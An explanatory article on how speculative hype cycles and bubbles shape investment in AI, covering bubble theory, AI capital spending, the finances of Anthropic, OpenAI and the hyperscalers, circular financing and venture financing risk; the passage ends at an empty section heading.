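# How speculative hype cycles affect where money and talent go in AI development

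## What is a speculative hype cycle?

A speculative hype cycle is a rise and fall in expectations about a new technology, along with the resulting swings in prices and investment. Investors come to believe that the technology will change the economy, they put money into companies working on it, and rising share prices appear to confirm the belief. Eventually expectations fall, then prices, and many of the companies close. Canals, railways, cars and the internet all went through such a cycle, and all of them changed the economy. A technology can therefore be important even when expectations of it are exaggerated, and economists still disagree about how much of the rise and fall comes from error.

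Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current case. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, and a Goldman Sachs model that implies about $765 billion of AI-related capital expenditure (capex) in 2026. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Sums this large affect which projects go ahead and where researchers work.

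Hype means public claims about a technology's future that go beyond the evidence and attract money, people or attention. A speculative bubble is a period in which an asset's price exceeds what its expected future cash flows can justify, because buyers expect to resell it at a higher price. Hype can exist without a bubble, as when a laboratory with no traded shares wins a grant with an inflated promise.

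### Fundamental value and the bubble on top of it

The definition of a bubble depends on fundamental value, the present value of the cash an asset is expected to pay its owner. The standard way to calculate it is to discount each future payment:

V = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CF_T/(1 + r)^T + TV/(1 + r)^T

Here CF is the cash the asset yields each year, r is the yearly return investors require for an asset of that risk, and TV is the asset's estimated worth at the end of the forecast. If investors require 10%, a share that will pay $10 a year forever is worth 10/0.10, or $100. If the payment starts at $10 and grows by 5% a year, the share is worth 10/(0.10 − 0.05), or $200. At 8% growth, it is worth $500. Most of a young technology company's cash lies far in the future, so modest disagreements about growth lead to very large disagreements about price.

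Wang and Chen write the observed price as P = F + B, where F is fundamental value and B is the bubble. Suppose the $100 share trades at $150, so B is $50. A buyer who requires a 10% return needs $15 in the first year. The dividend provides $10, so the price has to rise by $5, to $155. Because fundamental value stays at $100, the whole increase goes to the bubble, which grows 10%, from $50 to $55. The bubble has to keep growing 10% a year, reaching about $130 after ten years and about $336 after twenty. If the price stays at $150, the holder earns 6.7% and has a reason to sell.

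When buyers know that the bubble may burst, it must grow faster while it survives to give them the same average return. With a 20% chance of collapse each year, a surviving bubble must grow by 37.5% in one year, from $50 to $68.75 (0.8 × 68.75 = 55). Economists call this a rational bubble because buyers know the risk and the price growth compensates them for it. This explains why prices can accelerate shortly before they fall.

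However, fundamental value can only be estimated. The economist Eugene Fama has long objected that any test for mispricing also tests the analyst's own model of value. If an AI company looks expensive, the market may be wrong, or the analyst may have left out a source of growth. Wang and Chen accept this objection, so they look for several signs at once, such as a widening gap between price and estimated value, explosive price growth and weak revenue, and treat none of them as proof.

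### Why informed traders may leave a high price alone

The simplest account of markets, in which traders sell an overpriced share until its price falls, assumes that sceptics can sell shares they do not own. To do this they must sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. Short selling costs money and is mostly impossible for private companies. Suppose optimists value a share at $140, pessimists value it at $60, and the optimists have enough money to buy every share on offer. Pessimists who cannot sell short stay out of the market, and the price settles near $140. That price reflects only the optimists' opinion, even though the average opinion may be far lower.

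The dot-com crash is some evidence for this mechanism. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) reports research that links the timing of the crash to the end of lock-up periods, when well-informed insiders became free to sell their shares. Venture capital funds paid out more than $20 billion to their investors in the first three months of 2000, over five times as much as two quarters earlier. The timing is only suggestive, because other things happened in those months too.

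Short selling is also risky for those who can do it. In the example of the $150 share, there is a 20% chance that the bubble bursts within the year, in which case a short seller gains $40 after paying the lender the $10 dividend. If the bubble survives, the short seller loses $28.75 and may have to find more collateral or close the position. A fund that correctly predicts the eventual fall can still lose money if its clients withdraw theirs before it happens.

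Meanwhile, the rising price itself attracts buyers. Many investors expect recent returns to continue, so they buy, which pushes the price higher and draws in the next group. An informed trader who notices this can bet against the crowd or join it. Joining is profitable as long as others stay in, so a trader may buy a share they believe is overpriced, planning to sell just before the rest. As long as enough informed traders guess that the others won't sell yet, the people best able to correct the price help keep it high.

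### Stories that spread like epidemics

People who extrapolate from past gains need some reason to think that this time the gains will last, and they usually find it in a story. In *Narrative Economics*, the economist Robert Shiller (2017) defines a narrative as a simple story or easily expressed explanation that people want to pass on because it stirs the emotions of others or serves their own interests. A narrative may be true, false or partly true.

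Shiller borrows a model of disease from 1927. It divides a population into people who have not yet caught the story (S), people who are spreading it (I) and people who have lost interest (R). With a contagion rate c and a recovery rate q, the number of spreaders changes according to

dI/dt = cSI − qI

The first term counts successful retellings and the second counts people who stop retelling. In Shiller's example there are 100 people, one initial spreader, c = 0.005 and q = 0.05. At the start, each spreader convinces about half a person per period (0.005 × 99), while only 5% of spreaders lose interest. The number of spreaders grows until only 10 people have not heard the story. After that, each spreader convinces fewer than 0.05 people per period, so the number of spreaders shrinks. Interest therefore rises and then falls, even though both rates stay constant and no bad news arrives.

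How far a story eventually spreads depends on the ratio of c to q. In this population, it reaches more than half the people once the ratio exceeds about 0.014. In the equation, whether the story is correct matters only so far as truth makes it more contagious. One of Shiller's cases is the Laffer curve, the idea that a tax cut can raise tax revenue. The economist Arthur Laffer reputedly introduced the curve in 1974, but it drew little public notice. It began to spread rapidly in 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published an account of Laffer drawing it on a restaurant napkin for White House officials. Newspaper mentions peaked in 1981.

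The claim that stories drive the economy is the weak point of this account. Shiller knows of no controlled experiment showing that narratives cause economic fluctuations, and he admits that booms could instead produce optimistic stories. There is better evidence that irrelevant events can influence investors' beliefs. In a survey by Shiller and two colleagues, wealthy and institutional investors gave higher odds of a stock market crash if an earthquake had struck within 30 miles of them in the previous 30 days.

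### From frenzy to wide use

Shiller's model applies to any story. The economist Carlota Perez makes a narrower claim, that a great bubble is a regular stage in the adoption of each major technology. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) describes a sequence that takes more than half a century. A breakthrough is followed by two or three decades of "installation", in which financiers control investment and competing firms try out the new technology. This period ends in a bubble and a collapse. Governments then rebuild the rules for finance, producing companies take control of investment, and "deployment" spreads the benefits across the economy.

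| Start | Technology | Bubble | Collapse | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Mechanised industry, canals | Canal mania | 1793 | Great British leap |
| 1829 | Steam, railways | Railway mania | 1847 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | Steel, heavy engineering | Several, in infrastructure for world trade | 1890–93 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era |
| 1908 | Cars, oil, petrochemicals | Roaring twenties | 1929 | Boom after the Second World War |
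| 1971 | Computing and telecommunications | Internet mania, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08 | Still open when Perez wrote |

Perez cites an estimate that railways took 7% of British national income and nearly 55% of gross fixed investment at the peak in 1847. Perez argues that investors put in too much because they confuse technical certainty with commercial certainty. After years of trials, engineers know what they can build, and canal promoters could indeed join almost any two rivers. But as more firms enter, it becomes less certain that any one of them will find enough customers.

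Perez also separates bubbles that start from an attractive technology, as in 1997 to 2000, from bubbles that start from cheap credit, as in 2004 to 2007. Only the first kind concentrates investment on new technology. This distinction is useful and probably the strongest part of the theory. The regular sequence is weaker because it rests on five cases, all picked in hindsight, and the fifth fits only if two different bubbles count as one. The sequence also gives little guidance on AI, since by Perez's dates the AI boom falls in what should be the calm deployment of computing, unless it is the start of a sixth surge.

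A better-known account is the "hype cycle", which the technology research firm Gartner has published since 1995. The curve has five phases. An "innovation trigger" first draws attention to a technology. Publicity then leads to a "peak of inflated expectations", and poor results lead to a "trough of disillusionment". Users learn what the technology is good for during the "slope of enlightenment", and it becomes ordinary at the "plateau of productivity". Gartner places technologies on this curve every year. In its latest edition for AI, Gartner (2026) reports that concerns about generative AI have moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and repay their cost.

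*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) describes the chart as a strong influence on the technology strategy and investment decisions of large firms. The chart's record is poor. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* says its predictions held up "Not that well". The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth go through the whole course from excitement to despondency to wide adoption. Many spread without these swings, and about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

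Another problem with reading Gartner's curve as a measure of technical maturity is that a model with no variable for technology can produce roughly the same shape. In a variant of the epidemic model that Shiller describes, people who have lost interest in a story can catch it again, so the number of people spreading it rises, falls and then settles above zero.

### A bubble shape without a mistake

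Share prices may follow a textbook rise and fall without any hype. Part of this pattern can occur even without a financial market. Janeway and colleagues point to studies of 46 new products, from cars to penicillin, in which companies rushed into the market and most later left, all before a formal venture capital industry existed. Nobody knew at first which design customers would want, so many firms tried different ones, and those with the wrong design closed.

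*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) extends this reasoning to share prices. In its model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will raise or lower productivity, so a rational investor tries it on a small scale, in a few new companies, and watches the results. The rest of the economy adopts it only if the estimated gain passes a threshold.

At first the new companies are so small that their failure would hardly affect anyone's total wealth. Investors can diversify this risk away, so they don't ask for extra return. Uncertainty about growth also makes the shares more valuable, because growth compounds. A company certain to grow by 5% a year will be 2.7 times its present size in twenty years, while one equally likely to grow by 0% every year or 10% every year will be 3.9 times as large on average.

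Then good news arrives, raising expected profits and prices. But the same news makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and if that happens, a disappointment would hurt everybody at once. Investors can no longer diversify this risk away, so they demand a higher return for holding it, and a higher required return (the r in the discounting formula) means a lower price. In the model's pricing equation, the term for uncertainty about the technology has a weight of +1 when adoption is impossible and 1 − 2γ once it happens, where γ measures risk aversion. Pástor and Veronesi set γ to 4 in their simulations, so the weight falls from +1 to −7. The effect of higher profits is stronger at first, but the effect of higher required returns later overtakes it, so prices rise and then fall.

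The investor in the model never expects the fall. Only about 2% of simulated technologies reach wide adoption, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. Historians who study "technological revolutions" look only at that 2%, where a rise followed by a fall is typical, so they see a pattern that people at the time could not see.

The evidence partly supports this explanation. American railway shares fell by 58.3% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 33.9%, as railways were becoming the dominant form of transport. The railway shares' beta, a measure of how strongly they moved with the rest of the market, rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856. The beta of the Nasdaq, the exchange where most internet companies traded, doubled between 1997 and 2002. Theories of investor error do not usually predict these increases. But the railway estimates have wide margins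 of error, and there was also a banking panic in 1857. Pástor and Veronesi also use their model to date the internet's large-scale adoption to 2002, which makes the Nasdaq test easier to pass.

So a crash cannot by itself show that hype caused the boom before it. But the model has a large gap, which Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge. It has no implications for investment, because the investor puts only a negligible amount into the new technology before adopting it, so it cannot explain the billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre that companies laid in the 1990s and were still not using in 2009. Pástor and Veronesi call that significant overinvestment and allow that irrationality may have contributed to it. This overinvestment matters more to the question of where money and people go than how prices rose and fell.

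### Misallocation needs a baseline

Misallocation is a distribution of money or people that yields less value, by a stated measure, than another available distribution. Unused fibre is plainly wasteful compared with what a planner who knew the future would have built, but less clearly so compared with what a careful investor would have built with the information available in 1998. A count of failed companies can't establish misallocation either, since most entrants also failed in the 46 product histories. The relevant number is how many more failed, or how much more money went into them, than ordinary experimentation would require.

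The measure of value matters as much. Railway investors could lose their savings on lines that served passengers for a century, a bad result for the investors and possibly a good one for the country. The choice of measure is wider still with AI, because some of the work is meant to prevent harm and earns little or nothing for whoever pays for it.

Safety work is research, testing and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Capabilities work is the research, engineering and computing meant to make the systems able to do more. The two overlap. Training a model on human feedback, for example, can make it both less likely to give dangerous answers and easier to sell. Their funding sources differ more clearly. Capabilities work gets commercial money from customers, venture investors, shareholders and lenders, and from large technology companies that build data centres out of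 their profits. Safety work gets money from philanthropic foundations and from governments, which run bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. It also gets money from the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs pay their safety teams out of the same revenue and investment that fund their other work.

Because safety work and other AI development draw on the same budget, a boom can look good or bad for safety depending on whether one looks at the amount spent or the share of the budget. Suppose a lab's budget grows from $1 billion to $10 billion while the share for safety work drops from 5% to 2%. Safety spending still quadruples, from $50 million to $200 million. Whether the public is better protected depends on how much more dangerous the systems became as the other $9.8 billion went into them, which neither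 the amount nor the share measures.

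## Is the AI boom a bubble?

No single figure can show whether AI companies are in a bubble, because their fundamental value can only be estimated. But analysts can compare investment in AI with the revenue it generates, and calculate how much that revenue would have to grow for the investment to pay off.

### The size of the boom

The estimate of $765 billion in AI capex for 2026 is a scenario, not a forecast. In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) took Wall Street's estimates of data-centre sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and added the cost of the buildings and power the chips would need. On the same assumptions, yearly spending reaches $1.6 trillion in 2031. Goldman Sachs' newer *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment at $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. It starts from the capex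 of the hyperscalers, the technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that run the largest data centres, then subtracts their 2022 spending and adds spending by private companies and companies abroad.

Investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in 2025. Adding this figure to capex would count some of the money twice, because AI companies spend part of what they raise on computing.

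Much of the capital spending becomes revenue for chipmakers. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and the company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter.

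Economists disagree about how the AI boom compares with earlier ones. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment in the United States to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, which is within the range of 2% to 5% that earlier technology booms reached at their peaks. In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects investment of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP per year and more than railways, highways or telecommunications took. Neither projection reaches the 7% of national income that Perez cites for British railways in 1847. A large investment can be a good one if the technology is valuable enough, so the size of the boom is weak evidence of a bubble without data on revenue.

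### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, as it prepared to list its shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributes the loss mainly to computing power it rented on short contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Excluding share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it made a profit equal to 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

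Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). An accounting adjustment on financing agreements makes up $94 billion of that loss. In the third quarter, most of the net loss came from notes that holders can convert into Anthropic shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a cost even though no cash leaves the company. The operating result is therefore a better guide to whether revenue from customers covers the cost of running the business.

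Anthropic's spending commitments carry more risk. They total $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also mentions an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, or roughly a year's revenue at the same rate. With $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, Anthropic could get through that year even if revenue stopped growing, but the later payments depend on growth.

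Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The first day's closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors require a 10% return and expect cash payments to grow by 5% a year forever, the company would have to pay them $87.5 billion in the first year to justify that price, which is more than its entire annualized revenue. Buyers must therefore expect several more years of very fast growth. That assumption is demanding, though less strange for a company whose revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year.

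OpenAI's growth seems to have paused. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI's revenue should be compared with Anthropic's with some care, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full.

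### What a data centre has to earn

Wang and Chen give a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself:

yearly revenue ≥ capex/L + running costs + r × K

L is the number of years the equipment lasts, K is the capital invested and r is the return investors require. The first term spreads the purchase price over the equipment's life.

At the prices in Lee and Greenbaum's scenario, a data centre with 100,000 chips would cost $13.45 billion. The chips cost $80,500 each, including the surrounding hardware, or $8.05 billion in total. They draw 3 kilowatts each, or 300 megawatts together. The building costs $15 million per megawatt, or $4.5 billion. Cooling and other losses add 20% to the power demand, so the site needs 360 megawatts of new generation, which costs $0.9 billion at $2,500 per kilowatt. The example assumes that the building lasts 20 years, the power supply lasts 25 years,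 running costs are $0.5 billion a year and investors require a 10% return.

| Yearly amount, in billions of dollars | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Building and power supply | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Running costs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% return on $13.45 billion | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Revenue needed | 4.79 | 3.45 |

The shorter chip life raises the necessary revenue by 39%. If the owner sells every chip-hour, it has to charge $5.47 per hour with the shorter life and $3.94 with the longer one. If a fifth of the hours go unsold, the prices rise to $6.83 and $4.92. These figures are for the first year. The return investors need falls as the equipment wears out, so an owner who spreads the whole cost evenly, like a mortgage, needs about $4.4 billion or $3.0 billion a year, which hardly changes the gap between the two cases.

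The argument about a bubble therefore depends heavily on how long chips stay useful, and the evidence is mixed. Nvidia releases a better generation every year, which makes older chips less competitive. Yet Lee and Greenbaum note that rental prices for two older Nvidia models, the A100 and H100, are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five or six years or more. They add that these prices may only reflect the current shortage. If so, chips would lose value fastest during an oversupply, when it would also be hardest to earn back their cost.

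At the same proportions, the full $765 billion of capex for 2026 would need to bring in about $270 billion a year if chips last three years, or about $195 billion if they last six. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, a yearly rate of $108 billion. The labs don't have to cover the whole amount, because other customers and the hyperscalers' own search, advertising and software businesses also use the new data centres. But the labs also have to pay their staff, and the investment planned for 2027 will require additional revenue.

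### Suppliers that fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a company that then buys the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. If the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, it has given up $2.5 billion for a stake in the lab. That may be a good investment, but the sales don't show that anyone outside the arrangement wants to pay for AI. The stake will be worth $10 billion only if the lab eventually finds enough customers.

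The best-known example is Nvidia's deal to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI planned to buy more Nvidia chips. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *When it all comes crashing down*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, calls such complicated financing typical of bubbles. But Nvidia now sells more than $100 billion a quarter, so this deal could explain only a small part of its revenue even if all the money came back as orders.

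Long contracts can create the same dependence without any investment by the supplier. The software company Oracle signed a $300 billion deal to provide computing power to OpenAI, an amount equal to seven and a half years of OpenAI's revenue at the third-quarter rate. To fulfil it, Oracle has taken on nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of lease commitments for projects that haven't started, according to figures from the writer Ed Zitron cited in *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026). If OpenAI grows too slowly to pay Oracle, Oracle's creditors could also lose money.

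### The shift to borrowing

At first, the hyperscalers paid for the buildout mostly from their own profits. But by June 2025, capital spending had reached a record 60% of operating cash flow at Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The five largest hyperscalers issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, four times their yearly average over the previous five years. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate borrowing, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

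Some of the borrowing does not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. Typically, a separate company borrows money to build a data centre, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease or guarantees part of the debt, which persuades lenders to take part. Meta raised $30 billion this way in October 2025, about as much as it raised from ordinary bonds that month. The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this figure includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, and is not a forecast of losses.

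Debt makes a disappointment more dangerous because a borrower has to pay interest on fixed dates or default, while shareholders can wait for a late project to earn money. Wang and Chen warn that loans may also outlast the economic life of the data centres they paid for, as happened with some optical fibre networks in the early 2000s.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that lenders, suppliers and customers now depend on one another in ways that outsiders cannot easily trace, so trouble in one place is more likely to spread. It also suggests that AI companies' demand for capital may be raising interest rates for other borrowers. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, before a partial recovery, but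 the Bank saw little effect on other markets.

### Whether the profits will last

The main strength of the case against a bubble is that the revenue and profits are real. Nvidia's data-centre revenue doubled in a year, at a gross margin of about 75%. Chips, memory and grid connections are scarce, and Wang and Chen point out that scarcity can justify high profits until supply catches up. Goldman Sachs tracks indicators that tend to move before AI capex, such as chip rental prices and imports of chipmaking equipment into Taiwan and South Korea. In August 2026, all of them were near the top of their range since 2022.

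Share prices also look less extreme relative to profits than they did in 2000. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites John Higgins, an economist at the research firm Capital Economics, on the ratio of technology companies' share prices to their earnings. Higgins reports that this ratio peaked in late 2024 at about half its dot-com height, and by March 2026 was at its lowest since the pandemic.

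Higgins does not find this reassuring, because the bubble may be in the earnings themselves. Chip accounting shows how this could happen. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of chips from a supplier with a 75% gross margin. The supplier reports $75 billion of gross profit immediately. The hyperscaler expects the chips to last five years, so it reports a cost of $20 billion a year. In the first year, the two companies' combined profits rise by $55 billion before any customer has paid for AI. If the hyperscaler then stops buying, the supplier no longer earns the $75 billion, but the hyperscaler still reports the $20 billion cost for four more years. A low price-to-earnings ratio is weak evidence against a bubble if the earnings depend on a buildout that may end.

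Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes a related argument using industry-wide data. He calculated an average profit margin of 41% for makers of chips and equipment in August 2026, and −59% for companies that sell models and applications. He concludes that the boom's profits are "funded by investors rather than earned from customers". In this view, the chipmakers' profits depend on the labs' ability to keep raising money.

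The third-quarter accounts support Slok's argument for OpenAI, which lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. The argument fits Anthropic much less well, since customers paid for about 97% of its operating expenses. It also leaves out the hyperscalers, which buy many of the chips with profits from advertising, software and cloud services. That money comes from customers too, though most are paying for something other than AI. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that spending on AI infrastructure still far exceeds what people pay for AI, and that somebody has to keep covering the difference until revenue catches up.

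### What productivity data can show

AI companies can keep increasing their revenue only if customers benefit from the products. In 2025 surveys of companies, the software company Atlassian found that 96% had seen no significant productivity gains, and researchers at MIT found that 95% had got no return from their trials of generative AI. The consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue to pay for its planned data centres and would probably fall $800 billion short.

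The surveys are now old for such a fast-moving technology, and AI has since become more capable and more widely used, but its effects on the whole economy are still hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper that mostly uses evidence up to June 2026, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It judges AI's effect on productivity growth to be small so far, and attributes the recent improvement in American productivity to factors that predate generative AI.

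Controlled studies do find gains on particular tasks. Wang and Chen cite experiments in which AI helped people write faster and better, and a study of customer support in which the least experienced workers gained most. One explanation for the gap between the two kinds of evidence is the "productivity J-curve". Companies first spend time and money training staff and reorganising work, which lowers measured productivity, and benefit later. Electric motors took decades to raise factory output for a similar reason.

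Weak productivity data in 2026 is therefore to be expected whether AI is overrated or is valuable but at an early stage. The data does show how much investors are assuming. The finance professor Jessica Wachter calculates that $1 trillion of spending by the large technology companies may require productivity to nearly triple, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026). Even large productivity gains would not guarantee good returns, because if competition forces AI companies to cut prices, most of the benefit goes to their customers. Anthropic's price reductions and discounts already lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

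### The effect on GDP

The buildout also adds to GDP while it is under way, whether or not it later makes a profit. In September 2025, Deutsche Bank warned that the United States might already be in recession without technology companies' spending. The economist Jason Furman estimates a much smaller effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare what happened with a simulation in which data-centre investment stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

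By the third quarter of 2026, that investment was above trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which creates income abroad and adds nothing to American output. In the model, which also accounts for other effects such as higher interest rates, the buildout has raised GDP by about 0.3%. Higher share prices also make people wealthier, so they spend more. With this effect included, the buildout has raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

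If the buildout stopped and the gains in AI shares vanished, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. This would be noticeable but well short of a recession. Furman stresses that the estimate comes from a single model. The model also responds to good and bad shocks in basically the same way, whereas the Bank of England worries that a fall could set off defaults and forced sales, which have no equivalent when prices rise. The estimate leaves out any gains in productivity, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but calls "debatable and not large".

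### How often steep rises end in crashes

Past booms provide a rough base rate for crashes. *Bubbles for Fama* (Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, 2019) found 40 cases since the 1920s in which an American industry's share prices at least doubled in two years and rose far more than the market. In 21 of them, share prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

However, average returns after these steep rises were not unusually low, because the industries that avoided a crash often kept rising. An investor who sold every time an industry doubled would have missed those gains. Wang and Chen say that a steep rise makes a crash more likely, but does not mean investors lose money on average. Crashes were more common when prices had been volatile and companies had issued many new shares. Anthropic's record share sale is a warning sign by that standard, although a single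 offering is weak evidence about a whole industry.

The base rate also rests on only 40 cases, which aren't independent because industries often boom at the same time. Even if they were independent, 21 out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 68%. It's unclear whether AI belongs among these cases. Furman notes that seven companies at the centre of the buildout have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. But their rise took almost four years, and the seven are the winners rather than a whole industry.

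Finally, a crash does not prove there was a bubble, as Pástor and Veronesi's model shows. A share that doubles and then loses 40% is still 20% above its starting price, which may have been too low. The base rate of roughly one in two is most useful to those planning for a crash, such as lenders or labs that depend on new funding, because odds that high are worth preparing for whatever the cause.

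### Different risks in different parts of the industry

Wang and Chen argue that the question of whether "AI" is a bubble is too broad, because a chipmaker with large profits and a start-up with none have little in common. They divide the industry into layers and ask what supports prices in each and what could undermine them.

| Layer | What supports prices | What could undermine them |
|---|---|---|
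| Chips | Actual sales, high margins, scarcity | A few large customers, duplicate orders during shortages, rival chips |
| Cloud platforms | Existing business customers, strong finances | Defensive spending that earns low returns |
| Data centres and power | Limited sites and grid connections | Overbuilding, equipment that ages faster than the loans |
| AI models | Rapid adoption | Computing costs, competition from similar models, opaque deals |
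| Applications | Tools for particular industries | Products that add little to another company's model |
| Start-ups | A chance of very large success | High valuations with little revenue |

They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits, speculative data-centre projects, and assets whose value depends on distant productivity gains. The large chip and cloud companies look safer to them, although even a strong company can be overpriced if investors assume that today's shortages will last.

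Wang and Chen's division into layers is useful, but their conclusion is mostly a judgement based on other people's research. They wrote a review and a plan for future studies, and they state that they produced no new estimates. They propose sorting each layer into one of four categories, from "buildout" to "fragile bubble", but they give no numerical thresholds and have not yet run the statistical tests they describe. Their evidence dates from May 2026, before Anthropic published its accounts and before OpenAI's growth slowed. Their conclusion would also be hard to refute, since almost every boom contains some overpriced companies.

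The layers are also less separate than they appear in the table. Wang and Chen propose to test whether AI investment relies on demand from companies whose revenue comes from other companies' AI investment. If it does, the sales that make chipmakers look safe would depend partly on the labs and data-centre projects that look risky. A chipmaker with a 75% margin can survive a fall in orders far more easily than an indebted data-centre developer. But its share price already reflects the expectation that orders will continue, so its shareholders could lose heavily even if the company is never in danger.

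## How does a boom change which projects get money?

Venture capital funds usually pay a young company in rounds, and before each round they look at the results and decide whether to continue. This limits their loss on a bad idea, but a company whose work is going well can also run out of money if the market turns before its next round. A boom makes that less likely, so investors can back projects they would otherwise refuse.

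### Financing risk

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) defines financing risk as the danger that a sound company cannot raise its next round even though its prospects have not worsened. Suppose two projects each need $10 million now, for a first stage that shows whether the project works, and $40 million later. Project A has a 10% chance of success and would then be worth $200 million. Project B has a 90% chance of success and would then be worth $70 million.

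If later funding is certain, A is worth 0.1 × (200 − 40) − 10 = 6, or $6 million. If later funding is available only half the time, A is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 160 − 10 = −2, or a loss of $2 million. Investors can protect a project from a later funding shortage by handing over all $50 million at the start, but then they can't stop after a bad result. B rarely has a bad result, so it is still worth 0.9 × 70 − 50 = 13, or $13 million. A would lose $30 million on average, because nine times out of ten its backers would pay for a second stage that had no chance of success.

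| Value in millions of dollars | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, later money certain | 6 | 17 |
| Two stages, later money available half the time | −2 | 3.5 |
| All the money at the start | −30 | 13 |

Project A is worth starting only if the chance of later funding is above 62.5%. In practice, it needs a hot market, when venture capital is plentiful and new companies are easy to finance. Project B gets money whether or not the market is hot. The risk compounds when a company needs several rounds. If it needs three more, each with an 80% chance of being available, it has only a 51% chance of getting them all.

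In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, there are always enough investors to fund every worthwhile project, but each has to guess whether the others will invest next time. If they expect the others to stay away, they stay away too, and the company closes. Expectations about funding can therefore be self-fulfilling even when there is no shortage of money. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Douglas Leone of the venture firm Sequoia Capital warned a partner that any company without at least a year's cash was in trouble.

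### More experiments or worse projects?

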